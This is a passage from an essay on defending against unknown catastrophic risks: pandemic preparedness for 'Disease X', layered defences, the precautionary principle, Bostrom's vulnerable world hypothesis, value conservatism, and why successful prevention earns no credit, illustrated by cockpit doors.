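Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between layers out of their calculation, but they give an example from aviation. Airports normally keep taxiing planes off runways used for take-off. After a terrorist attack at another airport, diverted planes so crowded the airport on Tenerife that this precaution failed, and two planes collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Nobody can list every common cause of failure in advance when the threats are unforeseen, so planners can only make the layers as different from each other as possible. This is the reason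 for Jebari's rule about barriers.

The layered model also raises a doubt about refuges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that new refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and people in existing shelters might survive anyway. If e is already small for most disasters, a new refuge would help only in the few cases where all of those people would die and its residents would survive. A germ with a long incubation period may be one such case, though a remote tribe with no contact with outsiders would also escape it.

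### Preparing for Disease X

Epidemic planners have done the most to turn these ideas into working programmes. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international epidemic "Disease X" (RTTNews, *WHO to identify pathogens that could cause future outbreaks and pandemics*). Disease X is a fairly easy case for threat-independent protection because planners already know that it will be a germ, multiply inside people, and have to spread from person to person. If general measures don't help against a threat they know this much about, they are unlikely to help against stranger ones.

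WHO has tried to reduce the ignorance further by studying whole families of viruses. Related viruses tend to have similar structures, so a vaccine for one gives researchers a head start on a vaccine for an undiscovered relative. VaccineNation's *WHO and CEPI call for broader pandemic research approach* describes a review in which more than 200 scientists assessed 1,652 pathogens from 28 viral families and a core group of bacteria. In 2026 WHO and its partners published research plans for ten viral families and a group of bacteria, according to *R&D roadmaps for pathogen families to reduce uncertainty about the next pandemic* from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. CEPI is also moving from preparing for one pathogen at a time to preparing for families.

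Someone would first have to notice an outbreak of Disease X. Most laboratory tests look for a genetic sequence from one known germ, so they miss new ones. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can pick up a virus nobody was looking for. Chinese scientists found the Covid-19 virus this way in fluid from patients' lungs. Sampling sewage extends the search to people who never see a doctor. But sewage is full of unfamiliar, harmless microbes, so a new sequence is weak evidence of an outbreak unless it is also becoming more common.

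In April 2026, WHO's *International Pathogen Surveillance Network launches second round of catalytic grant funding* (2026) announced $1.8 million for sequencing pathogens and monitoring wastewater in poorer countries. Global Health EDCTP3's *Renewed networks to strengthen outbreak preparedness in sub-Saharan Africa launched* (2026) reports that a European programme put €64 million into surveillance, training and outbreak response in the region.

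Protective equipment is the simplest of these measures because it requires no knowledge of the germ's biology. A respirator filters airborne particles whatever germ they carry, so health workers can wear it on the first day of an outbreak. Respirators don't protect against diseases that spread through water or insect bites, and stockpiled masks need regular replacement because they deteriorate.

Vaccines take longer because developers have to know what they are vaccinating against. A vaccine platform shortens the work by keeping most of the product the same from one disease to the next. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* describes two platforms. The University of Oxford's uses a harmless chimpanzee virus to carry genetic instructions for making a protein on the surface of the target virus. Moderna's uses messenger RNA wrapped in tiny particles of fat.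 Oxford and Moderna used these platforms for their Covid-19 vaccines, and they make a vaccine for another virus by changing the instructions.

The target for such platforms is the 100 Days Mission, which G7 and G20 leaders have endorsed. It calls for tests, treatments and vaccines to be ready for approval within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat.

An epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has shown how far away that is. The country declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, on 15 May 2026. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the first volunteers in an efficacy trial received a Bundibugyo-specific vaccine on 30 November. That was 199 days after the declaration, and the trial was only starting to test whether the vaccine works. By then the country had confirmed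 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

Scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, and it had caused two earlier outbreaks. Gavi explains that researchers considered it rare and gave priority to the Ebola virus that had caused most previous outbreaks. Planning from a ranked list left a gap in preparation for a virus just below the top, which is a good argument for preparing for whole virus families.

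The vaccine platforms did help. CEPI credits its earlier investment in them for the speed of the response, and although it was raising money when it said so, the claim is plausible. Both leading candidates reuse Covid-19 technology, and the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine by the time the vaccine entered the trial. CEPI is also supporting five candidates that use different technologies (*African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026), which makes them less likely to fail for the same reason.

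### Money and institutions in late 2026

In February 2026 the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects, according to *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026). In September CEPI (2026) was seeking $2.5 billion for its 2027–2031 strategy, and Norway and the United Kingdom together pledged up to $240 million, just under a tenth of the total. In October the British Department of Health and Social Care announced funding for eight vaccine projects (*£33.2m to protect public from future epidemics and pandemics*, 2026).

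These sums are small next to the possible losses. CEPI cites an estimate that future pandemics could cost the world economy more than $700 billion a year on average. Spread over five years, $2.5 billion is $500 million a year, which would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by one part in 1,400. The estimate is very uncertain, but even if it is ten times too high, the required reduction is only one part in 140. The benefit also depends on having clinics and health workers to deliver the vaccines.

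Political support for pandemic preparedness has become less secure. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the 100 Days Mission, found in its *Implementation Report 2026* that science was advancing while many countries' health and research budgets were shrinking. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but by September 2026 they had not settled its rules for sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them. Britain's statement that month, *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026), also backed a World Bank plan to let countries draw money for vaccines and treatments when warning signs first appear. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that health officials and drug company executives at an October conference urged governments to treat preparedness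 as "biodefence", a part of national security rather than an optional health expense.

### Bank capital as a buffer

Banks hold a reserve that works much like a safety factor. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and other assets, funded by $92 million of borrowing and $8 million of its shareholders' money. It can lose up to $8 million, whether from a property crash, a fraud or an epidemic, and still repay everyone it owes. Choosing the size of this buffer requires an estimate of how much the bank might lose, but not a prediction of the cause.

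Regulators still have to decide how large a loss to prepare for, which requires some forecasting. Many capital rules require less capital for assets that look safe. Before 2008, banks held little capital against highly rated mortgage securities, which then caused some of the worst losses. A limit on borrowing relative to total assets avoids that mistake because it ignores credit ratings, but it requires a bank with safe assets to hold as much capital as one with risky assets. Capital is also much less useful when one cause hits many banks at once, just as a common cause undermines layers of defence.

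### Whether resilience suits the unknown better

Risk analysis focuses on reducing the probability and size of losses, while resilience means keeping the most important functions going through a shock or restoring them afterwards. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, finds the two approaches about equally suitable for unknown threats, although resilience can look like the obvious choice because it seems to require no estimates.

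Baum's main objection is that people usually know something about a threat. If they knew nothing at all about it, they could analyze neither risk nor resilience. When the Black Death reached Venice, the Venetians knew nothing about bacteria, but they could see that something was spreading the disease and killing many people. They quarantined incoming ships, which Baum counts as both risk management and resilience.

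Baum is right about Disease X, where most of the useful preparation relies on partial knowledge of how germs behave. His objection is weaker for unknown unknowns such as the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer, which regulators could not have estimated from what they knew in 1970. A grain reserve can feed people after a disaster that nobody had analysed. But nobody can say how much grain to store without any analysis, so Baum's point applies more to how much protection to buy than to whether protection can work.

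Baum's other examples suggest that resilience can be the worse choice. Humanity could do little to withstand a superintelligent AI or extraterrestrials with vastly greater powers, so reducing the probability of encountering them would be more effective. For AI, that means paying attention to a particular technology before it exists, which is the kind of forecasting that threat-independent protection is supposed to make unnecessary.

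### What these measures cannot stop

Some disasters would reach people in any refuge on Earth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a threat that reaches everywhere people could live a "ubiquity risk", such as a deadly gamma-ray burst striking the entire planet. They suggest that settlements on other planets may one day offer some protection. Liu and colleagues add the example of physics experiments that could make the Earth's whole neighbourhood uninhabitable. Reducing vulnerability does little against such hazards, so the only real defence is to prevent them.

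People who wanted to kill everyone would also be hard to protect against because, unlike a virus, they could learn about the refuges, plan around them and search for survivors. General protection therefore works better against accidents and natural disasters than against deliberate attacks, unless its owners can keep some of it secret.

Another risk is that governments will buy the easiest measure and stop there. Liu and colleagues worry that politicians who would rather avoid costlier reforms could use a simple technical fix, such as more capacity for making vaccines, as a symbolic action. A country might then have excellent vaccine factories but still depend on a single crop.

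The most awkward limit is that these protections would not have been used against asbestos or CFCs, which support the first premise because they are among the best examples of harms that nobody had described. Neither would have led people to enter a refuge or draw on a grain store. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "latent risks" for cases in which many people do something harmful without knowing it, usually because the damage is indirect or delayed. Reserves and refuges are designed for sudden shocks, and by the time a slow harm becomes a shock, much of the damage may be permanent.

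Broad detection is more useful here. British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 from routine measurements they had begun in the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that CFCs damaged ozone. The measurements showed how serious the damage had become, but governments had to phase out CFCs to stop it.

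## Restricting change as a protection, and whether the status quo deserves it

The other way to protect the status quo is to restrict change so that new dangers never arise. This is appealing as a protection against slow harms. For example, a regulator who had kept CFCs off the market in the 1930s would have prevented a lot of damage to the ozone layer without knowing anything about ozone.

The argument for restricting change starts from our ignorance of how dangerous practices are. People have survived existing practices for a long time, which is evidence about how dangerous those practices are, just as it is for natural risks. A practice with a 3% chance each year of causing a catastrophe would have only about a 5% chance of going a century without one, so a practice that has done so is probably safer than that. A new practice has no such record, and its dangers may be unprecedented.

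A practice's clean record can mislead, because it only covers harms that somebody would have noticed. Manufacturers had been selling CFCs for about forty years before anyone suspected a problem. A clean record is also weak evidence of what will happen when a practice grows. Burning coal had little effect on the climate when few people did it.

### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties express this caution as the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. At its most extreme, the strong form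 forbids people from starting anything that could cause grave harm until they have shown it to be safe.

Few people would object to the weak form, but it doesn't protect against unknown unknowns. It covers how governments should treat a threat that somebody has already pointed out, such as antibiotic resistance in 1969. Only the strong form could have stopped CFCs in the 1930s, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the harm first.

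### A black ball in the urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument for going further than this. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

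Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, no institution can reliably make states co-operate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

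He describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

| What the technology does | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|
| Lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| Gives powerful states a strong reason to cause mass destruction | Weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
| Gives a great many people a reason to do slight damage | Fossil fuels, if the climate were several times more sensitive to them |
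| Causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

The accidental kind is closest to an unforeseeable catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

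Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow the most dangerous technologies, for example by discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, and to speed up protective ones. He acknowledges that this makes no sense if nobody can predict anything about a technology's dangers before it is invented. Selective restriction therefore works against known unknowns, but against unknown unknowns only where some clue reveals the danger in advance.

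He also doesn't expect much from reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He guesses that halving that number would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because the remaining half would still be far more people than many of these weapons require.

That leaves policing and global governance. To stop individuals, states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to catch anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to officers, who could question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. To stop states, the world would need an institution that could prohibit a weapon and enforce the ban. Some threats would require both, since an engineered plague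 could begin in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a black ball to appear before building any of this. The warning might come only days or hours ahead, and even after decades of living with an obvious nuclear danger, the United States and the Soviet Union disarmed only partly. He offers the hypothesis as one reason to build the system, but leaves open whether the reasons against it are stronger. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

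Bostrom's system is an odd way to protect the status quo, because the semi-anarchic condition it would end is the status quo. It would transform politics so that invention could continue. Anyone who wants to keep both present technology and present institutions would have to find another remedy or hope that the hypothesis is false.

### An agent that avoids the unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) turns the argument from ignorance into a theorem about a reinforcement learner, an artificial agent that learns from experience which actions earn it the most reward. In a complicated world, the agent's designers could not list every outcome it should avoid.

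The agent considers many models of how the world works and gives each a probability, which it updates as it learns. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, say 95%. It then scores each plan by the lowest reward it expects under any of the selected models, and chooses the plan with the highest score. Raising the threshold makes the agent more pessimistic, because it then considers less likely models too.

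Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who could be a person. It lets the mentor decide if every plan scores zero, and is more likely to do so the more reward it thinks the mentor's way of acting might earn.

In the proof, for any event that has never happened, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly, except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then, this model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no observation can favour the true model over it. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will very probably never discard this model. Any plan that causes the event then scores zero, and the agent either picks another plan or asks the mentor. The agent's designers don't need to describe the event, or even to have thought of it.

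Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever causing the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where β is the share of probability the agent considers, w is the probability it gave the true model at the start, and c is how probable the gloomy model was compared with the true one. If w is 1% and c is 10%, for example, designers who want to keep the probability below 1% need a β of more than 99.999%.

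In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor would and asks for help less and less often, so it does not end up paralysed. It can even do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads always gives twice as much reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

These results require the true model to be among the agent's models from the start. The models must also be able to detect the event, and the actual rewards must always stay above some positive minimum. Even then, the calculations would be too large to run the agent with anything but a very simple set of models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefits.

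A more basic limitation of the theorem as a guide for societies is that it applies to every unprecedented event in the relevant class, whether good, like the first vaccine, or bad, like the first atomic bomb. The agent leaves such events to its mentor, but no society has a mentor whose judgement about new things it can simply trust. The guarantee also covers only events the agent causes itself, so it would not stop an asteroid.

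### Whether strong precaution is coherent

The strong form of the precautionary principle may rule out everything, including inaction. Nobody has shown that research on dangerous viruses is safe, since one could escape from a laboratory. But nobody has shown that banning the research is safe either, since a ban could leave the world without a vaccine in the next pandemic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection at length. In practice, people avoid the problem by considering only the dangers of acting, and so assume without proof that inaction is safe.

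The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006, arguing that the principle is incoherent because it conflicts with other rules that reasonable decision-makers accept. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) explains and extends Peterson's two results.

Under one version of the principle, people should prefer whichever option is less likely to lead to catastrophe, and should be indifferent if the chances are equal. Suppose one policy carries a 9% chance of a famine that kills a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance of extinction, while another carries a 1% chance of the famine and a 9% chance of extinction. Each has a 10% chance of catastrophe, so this version implies that they are equally good, although the second is plainly worse. This is only a limited problem for the principle, because a defender can drop the rule about indifference and keep the rest.

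Peterson's other result uses a version of the principle so weak that he thought no advocate could reasonably reject it. Under this version, people should avoid the option that is more likely to lead to catastrophe, but only if the catastrophes are equally bad, neither chance is negligible, and the difference between the chances is large enough. He also assumed that people can trade some chance of catastrophe against benefits. Suppose a new source of energy would end poverty but raise the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2%. If that increase is large enough to count, the principle rules out the new source whatever its benefits. But if trade-offs are allowed, some benefit could be large enough to justify the new source.

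Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that the assumption about trade-offs contradicts what supporters of the principle believe, which is that ordinary benefits cannot make up for a catastrophe. He also objected to Peterson's assumption that people can compare the value of any two outcomes. Supporters most want to use the principle where such comparisons are impossible, so he thought the proof did not cover the most interesting cases.

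Stewart shows that the conflict remains without that assumption. It arises if there is just one pair of options where the option with a substantially higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. Such a pair can exist when people cannot compare most other outcomes, or even these two. A defender therefore has to deny that any such pair exists.

Stewart is right that a rule against ever accepting a substantially higher chance of catastrophe conflicts with the claim that doing so is sometimes acceptable. But "incoherent" is a strong word for this, since someone could keep the rule and give up the claim. They would then have to refuse the new energy source however many lives it would save, and few people would go that far.

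Stewart also describes a more moderate kind of precaution. The decision-maker starts with a range of reasonable probabilities and keeps only the options that are best on at least one of them. From those, the decision-maker picks the option whose lowest expected value across that range is highest.

Suppose a new crop would bring 10 units of benefit, and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. If experts put the chance of disaster between 0.1% and 5%, the expected value of allowing the crop runs from 10 − 1 = 9 down to 10 − 50 = −40, while a ban is worth 0. Allowing the crop is best on the low estimate and a ban is best on the high one, so both options pass the first step. The second step selects the ban, because its worst expected value is 0 and the crop's is −40. If the experts later narrow their range to between 0.1% and 0.5%, allowing the crop is worth at least 5, so the first step eliminates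 the ban.

Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that people avoid catastrophe first and weigh benefits afterwards. They would keep the ban even with the narrower range. Stewart's order is better for public policy because it lets research settle the matter. But it still needs experts to name the disaster and give a range for its probability, which they cannot do for an unknown unknown.

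### The risks of standing still

Restricting change can also block things that would protect people. When Covid-19 appeared, no regulator had approved a messenger RNA vaccine for human use. A government that refused anything without a long safety record would have had to refuse those vaccines while still facing the virus.

Enforcing restrictions also requires power that somebody could misuse. Bostrom lists the dangers of his own proposal. Universal surveillance could help a dictatorship crush rebellions or an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on everyone else. A harmful ideology that captured a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. This is the common-cause problem that weakens layers of defence, because one bad government could disable every country's ability to correct its mistakes.

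The status quo has risks of its own, and they accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. A society facing this risk would probably get through the century without a catastrophe, and could easily conclude that its way of life was safe.

Someone who wants to restrict a new technology should therefore compare its risk with the risk of going without it. Suppose a technology carries a one-off 5% risk of catastrophe when people introduce it, but then halves the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the better choice depends on how far ahead one looks:

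| Years ahead | Chance of catastrophe without the technology | Chance of catastrophe with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 14.0% |
| 200 | 33.0% | 22.2% |

A government would reject the technology if it cared only about the next 20 years, and accept it if it cared about the next century. But a temporary ban would be worth it if ten years of research would cut the one-off risk from 5% to 1%, because waiting would add only about one percentage point of ordinary risk. Delaying for a purpose like this is easier to defend than a general suspicion of new things.

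### Valuing what already exists

The argument so far has been that the existing order is worth keeping because it is safer than the alternatives. Value conservatives think that existing things also deserve some preference for their own sake. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, their best-known defender, described the view in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) as a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it.

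Cohen's argument depends on the difference between a valuable thing and the amount of value in it. Suppose someone destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly better one. If only the amount of beauty matters, there is nothing to regret, because there is now more of it. Cohen thought this treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty, when it was worth caring about as a particular thing. He also defended conservatism on the grounds that people can value something because of their own connection with it, and that some things should be accepted as they are, since nobody can or should shape the whole world to their own purposes.

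Cohen was a Marxist and remained a socialist, so he did not mean to defend every existing institution. His conservatism covers only things that have value, and he did not think injustice has any, so an unjust law's age does not count in its favour. In practice, the valuable and the unjust are often hard to separate. All Souls College in Oxford was one of his favourite examples of something worth preserving. When Harry (2007) recommended an earlier version of the paper in *The Truth in Conservatism*, one reader complained that Cohen praised the college's independence without dwelling on its reliance on investment income.

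Cohen also declined to say how much weight existing value should have when it conflicts with other things. He compared his job to choosing the ingredients of a cake, not the proportions. Harry objected that the relative importance of different values is also a question for philosophers. Anyone who wants to restrict change needs to know that weight, because a tiny preference for existing things would justify almost no restrictions.

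*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) separates three views about why existing things deserve protection. Nebel calls Cohen's view existential conservatism, which says we have a reason to preserve anything that exists and is valuable for more than its usefulness. He thinks this covers too much. Nobody has a reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. The view also gets restoration wrong, because if All Souls College turned itself into a Christian rock record label, there would be some reason to preserve the label and none to bring back the college.

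According to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's attitudinal conservatism, people should preserve a valuable thing because they value it and are attached to it, and they cannot be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. This view handles the cases of sandcastles and sensations better, but it gives no reason to preserve things that nobody has come to value. Most people would think it wrong to destroy an untouched wilderness on a distant planet, even to make room for a more beautiful one.

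Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, bases the reason to preserve a thing on what is good for that thing. On this view, some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and we should preserve such a thing when surviving is good for it. A replacement does not make up for the loss, because coming into existence is not better for the replacement than never existing. The idea is most convincing when applied to people. Killing someone and creating another person with an equally good life would be terrible for the victim and would give the new person no benefit that could balance the harm.

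How far Nebel's view protects the status quo depends on which things are worth caring about for their own sake. He is inclined to include friendships, works of art and ecosystems, but accepts that others may include only people and animals. On the narrower view, institutions matter only because of what they do for people. Even on the broader view, an institution isn't worth caring about for its own sake just because it exists. Nebel's example is the Nazi Party, whose survival might have been good for it but was not worth anyone's concern.

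Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, doubts that Nebel has solved the problem of restoration. If the replacement for All Souls were just as valuable as the old college, Nebel's view would seem to favour whichever of them exists now. Quigley thinks attachment better explains the wish to restore things, because it fades slowly after a loss. Attachment needs a justification, and Quigley finds one in Cohen's idea of accepting some things as they are. Someone always looking for a better spouse will probably be less happy than someone who enjoys their marriage. The same reasoning limits what we should accept, since nobody should put up with a terrible marriage.

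Many of Cohen's examples may be explainable without a preference for existing things. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who judge actions by their results can count a thing's history as part of its value. An old cathedral may then be worth more than a prettier new one, so preserving it would produce the better result.

Value conservatism matters mainly as a reason to restrict change. Helping society withstand shocks can be justified without it, as long as a collapse would be worse than carrying on. But value conservatism supports restriction only modestly, and it is most convincing when the replacement is a little better than the original. It can help explain why a town should keep its old centre when a developer offers slightly nicer buildings, but it is a poor reason to refuse a vaccine that would save millions of people.

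### Burke and the distant future

The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Aschenbrenner builds on this idea in *Burkean Longtermism*. Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future, and many focus on how new technologies could change it. Aschenbrenner shares their concern for the distant future but starts from what people have inherited and will hand on. He trusts customs and institutions that have lasted more than plans worked out by reason alone.

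He argues mainly that confident plans for the future have a poor record. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have concluded that it was best to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force, and later generations may find today's plans just as mistaken. He would rather protect things that have done good over long periods, such as economic growth, and guard against long-standing threats such as war, plague and tyranny.

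Old institutions may contain lessons that nobody can fully explain, which is a reason to value the existing order even without any attachment to it. But an institution's long survival doesn't show that it does good. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, partly because the people who suffered most from it had the least power to end it. And an institution that has coped with centuries of war and plague still hasn't been tested against a danger that has never occurred.

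Aschenbrenner's view also gives little support to restricting change in general. He wants competition, experiments and ways of correcting errors, and worries that the world's cultures are becoming too alike. Burke himself thought that a state "without the means of some change" could not preserve itself. The economic growth Aschenbrenner wants to protect depends heavily on new technology, which is also the likely source of the worst new dangers. His argument is strongest as a case against irreversible plans, including plans to stop change permanently.

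### The reversal test

People may also prefer the existing order for no good reason, a tendency called status quo bias. In a 1989 experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered them the chance to swap. About nine in ten kept what they were given, although students who could choose freely between the two split almost evenly.

Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would make the world worse. Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would make the world better. If the answer is no, the person believes that the present level is about the best possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless something had pushed it there. The person should be able to explain why the present level is best, and if they can't, there is reason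 to suspect bias.

The test also applies to restrictions on technology. We could ask someone who opposes new technologies because of their unknown dangers whether society should give up some of the technologies it already has. If they reject both adding technologies and giving them up, they need to explain why the current set is about right. That set came about through a mixture of curiosity, profit and war, and nobody chose it for its safety.

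One reply is that changing anything has a cost. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, it had to move road signs and replace buses, and a country switching the other way would have faced similar costs. So it can be reasonable to oppose a change in either direction even if the present arrangement isn't the best. But a transition cost is usually paid once, while the benefits can last for generations. A change that costs 10 units and brings in 1 unit a year pays for itself in ten years.

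A second test from Bostrom and Ord makes this reply harder to use. Suppose a chemical in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence for as long as it stays there, and doctors can offset this with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless doctors reverse the treatment. Someone who would not reverse it seems to think higher intelligence is good after all. They could still appeal to the drawbacks of reversing the treatment, but only if those drawbacks outweigh the harm they expected from higher intelligence.

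The other reply is that change is risky. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify restricting change, because a change may turn out better than expected as well as worse, and keeping things as they are has risks too. The reply is much stronger when the worst outcome is permanent. A society can often pursue a missed benefit later but can't recover from destroying itself, so the possible gains and losses are not evenly balanced. This supports caution about irreversible changes in particular, such as releasing an engineered microbe that nobody can recall once it has spread around the world. By contrast, a farmer who tries a new crop in one field can plough it up if something goes wrong.

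## Why successful prevention earns no credit

The fourth premise is that institutions can be brought to pay for prevention whose success produces no visible event. In his 2004 essay on the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, Taleb explained why this is difficult. The commission had to give a full account of them and recommend ways to prevent similar attacks, and he thought this mandate had three flaws.

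Nassim Taleb thinks the lessons people draw from a surprise are too specific, since the next one will probably be something else. In *On the Plumage of Birds* he compares such lessons to the Maginot Line, which France built along the route of an earlier German invasion. The German army went around it in 1940.

The mandate also encouraged investigators to judge officials in hindsight. Once investigators know which danger was real, they can easily find officials who neglected it. Taleb thought they should compare that neglect with the normal rate of neglect across all the dangers that might have occurred. The officials may have been working on other dangers, and if they prevented any, nobody would know.

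A government can reward a health department for lowering cancer rates because it can count cancers, but it can't easily reward a diplomat for a war that never started. People who want a good performance review therefore have a reason to work on things their managers can measure.

The commission's report, published a few months later, partly addressed the first criticism. It blamed a failure of imagination and recommended making imagination a routine part of government work, but the problem with rewards is harder to fix.

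### Locked cockpit doors

Taleb imagines a legislator who gets a law passed requiring locked, bulletproof cockpit doors on every airliner from September 10, 2001. The September 11 attacks don't happen. Airlines resent the expense, pilots resent the inconvenience, and voters may well throw the legislator out for wasting money. He retires thinking he achieved nothing. Taleb concedes that something else might have happened instead, which would make it even harder to give the legislator credit.

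His opponents would have had some good arguments. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Flightcrew Compartment Access and Door Designs* (2002), the older cockpit doors were mainly for privacy. Many of them vented or swung open if the cabin suddenly lost pressure, which protected the plane's structure, and they gave pilots a way out after a crash. Some airlines gave flight attendants keys so that they could help a sick pilot. After the attacks, the FAA ordered airlines to strengthen the doors, and it had to waive some of its safety rules temporarily so that they could do this quickly. Before the attacks, a regulator could reasonably have decided to leave the doors alone.

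The new doors also cost more than the FAA expected. It first estimated $12,000 to $17,000 per door, according to Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates*, but Flight International reported prices of $23,000 to $55,000. By the April 2003 deadline, airlines had fitted the doors to about 10,000 aircraft.

Stewart and Mueller's 2008 paper *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* estimated that hardened cockpit doors cost $40 million a year. It assumed that without the new security measures terrorists would repeat September 11 once a decade, killing an average of 300 people a year, and that the doors removed a sixth of this risk. On these assumptions, the doors would save 50 lives a year at $800,000 each. American regulators usually accept costs up to a limit of between $1 million and $10 million per life saved.

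The result depends heavily on how often the attacks would have happened. At one attack a century, the cost would be $8 million per life saved, and at one every thousand years it would be $80 million. Stewart and Mueller point out that no one died in a hijacking within the United States in the years before 2001. An analyst doing the same calculation in August 2001 could have assumed no deaths and concluded that the doors were not worth buying at any price.

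This matters less when comparing two measures against the same threat, because the assumed frequency affects both equally. Stewart and Mueller estimated that armed air marshals cost $180 million per life saved, 225 times as much as the doors. The ratio would be the same if attacks were ten times rarer.

On 24 March 2015, twelve years after the deadline, a locked cockpit door contributed to the deaths of all 150 people on a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The captain left the cockpit, and within half a minute the co-pilot, who was mentally ill, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The cockpit recorder picked up the door buzzer, knocking and then violent blows, but the co-pilot kept the door locked. The plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes later. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, found that the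 people who wrote the rules for the doors had assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit and had not fully considered one from inside.

One cargo airline had warned of a similar problem. According to the FAA's *Security Considerations on the Flightdeck of Transport Category Airplanes* (2005), the airline objected that if an intruder attacked while a pilot was out of the cockpit, a reinforced door would stop that pilot from returning to help. It was worried about hijackers rather than its own pilots, and it also complained that the rule put it at a competitive disadvantage.

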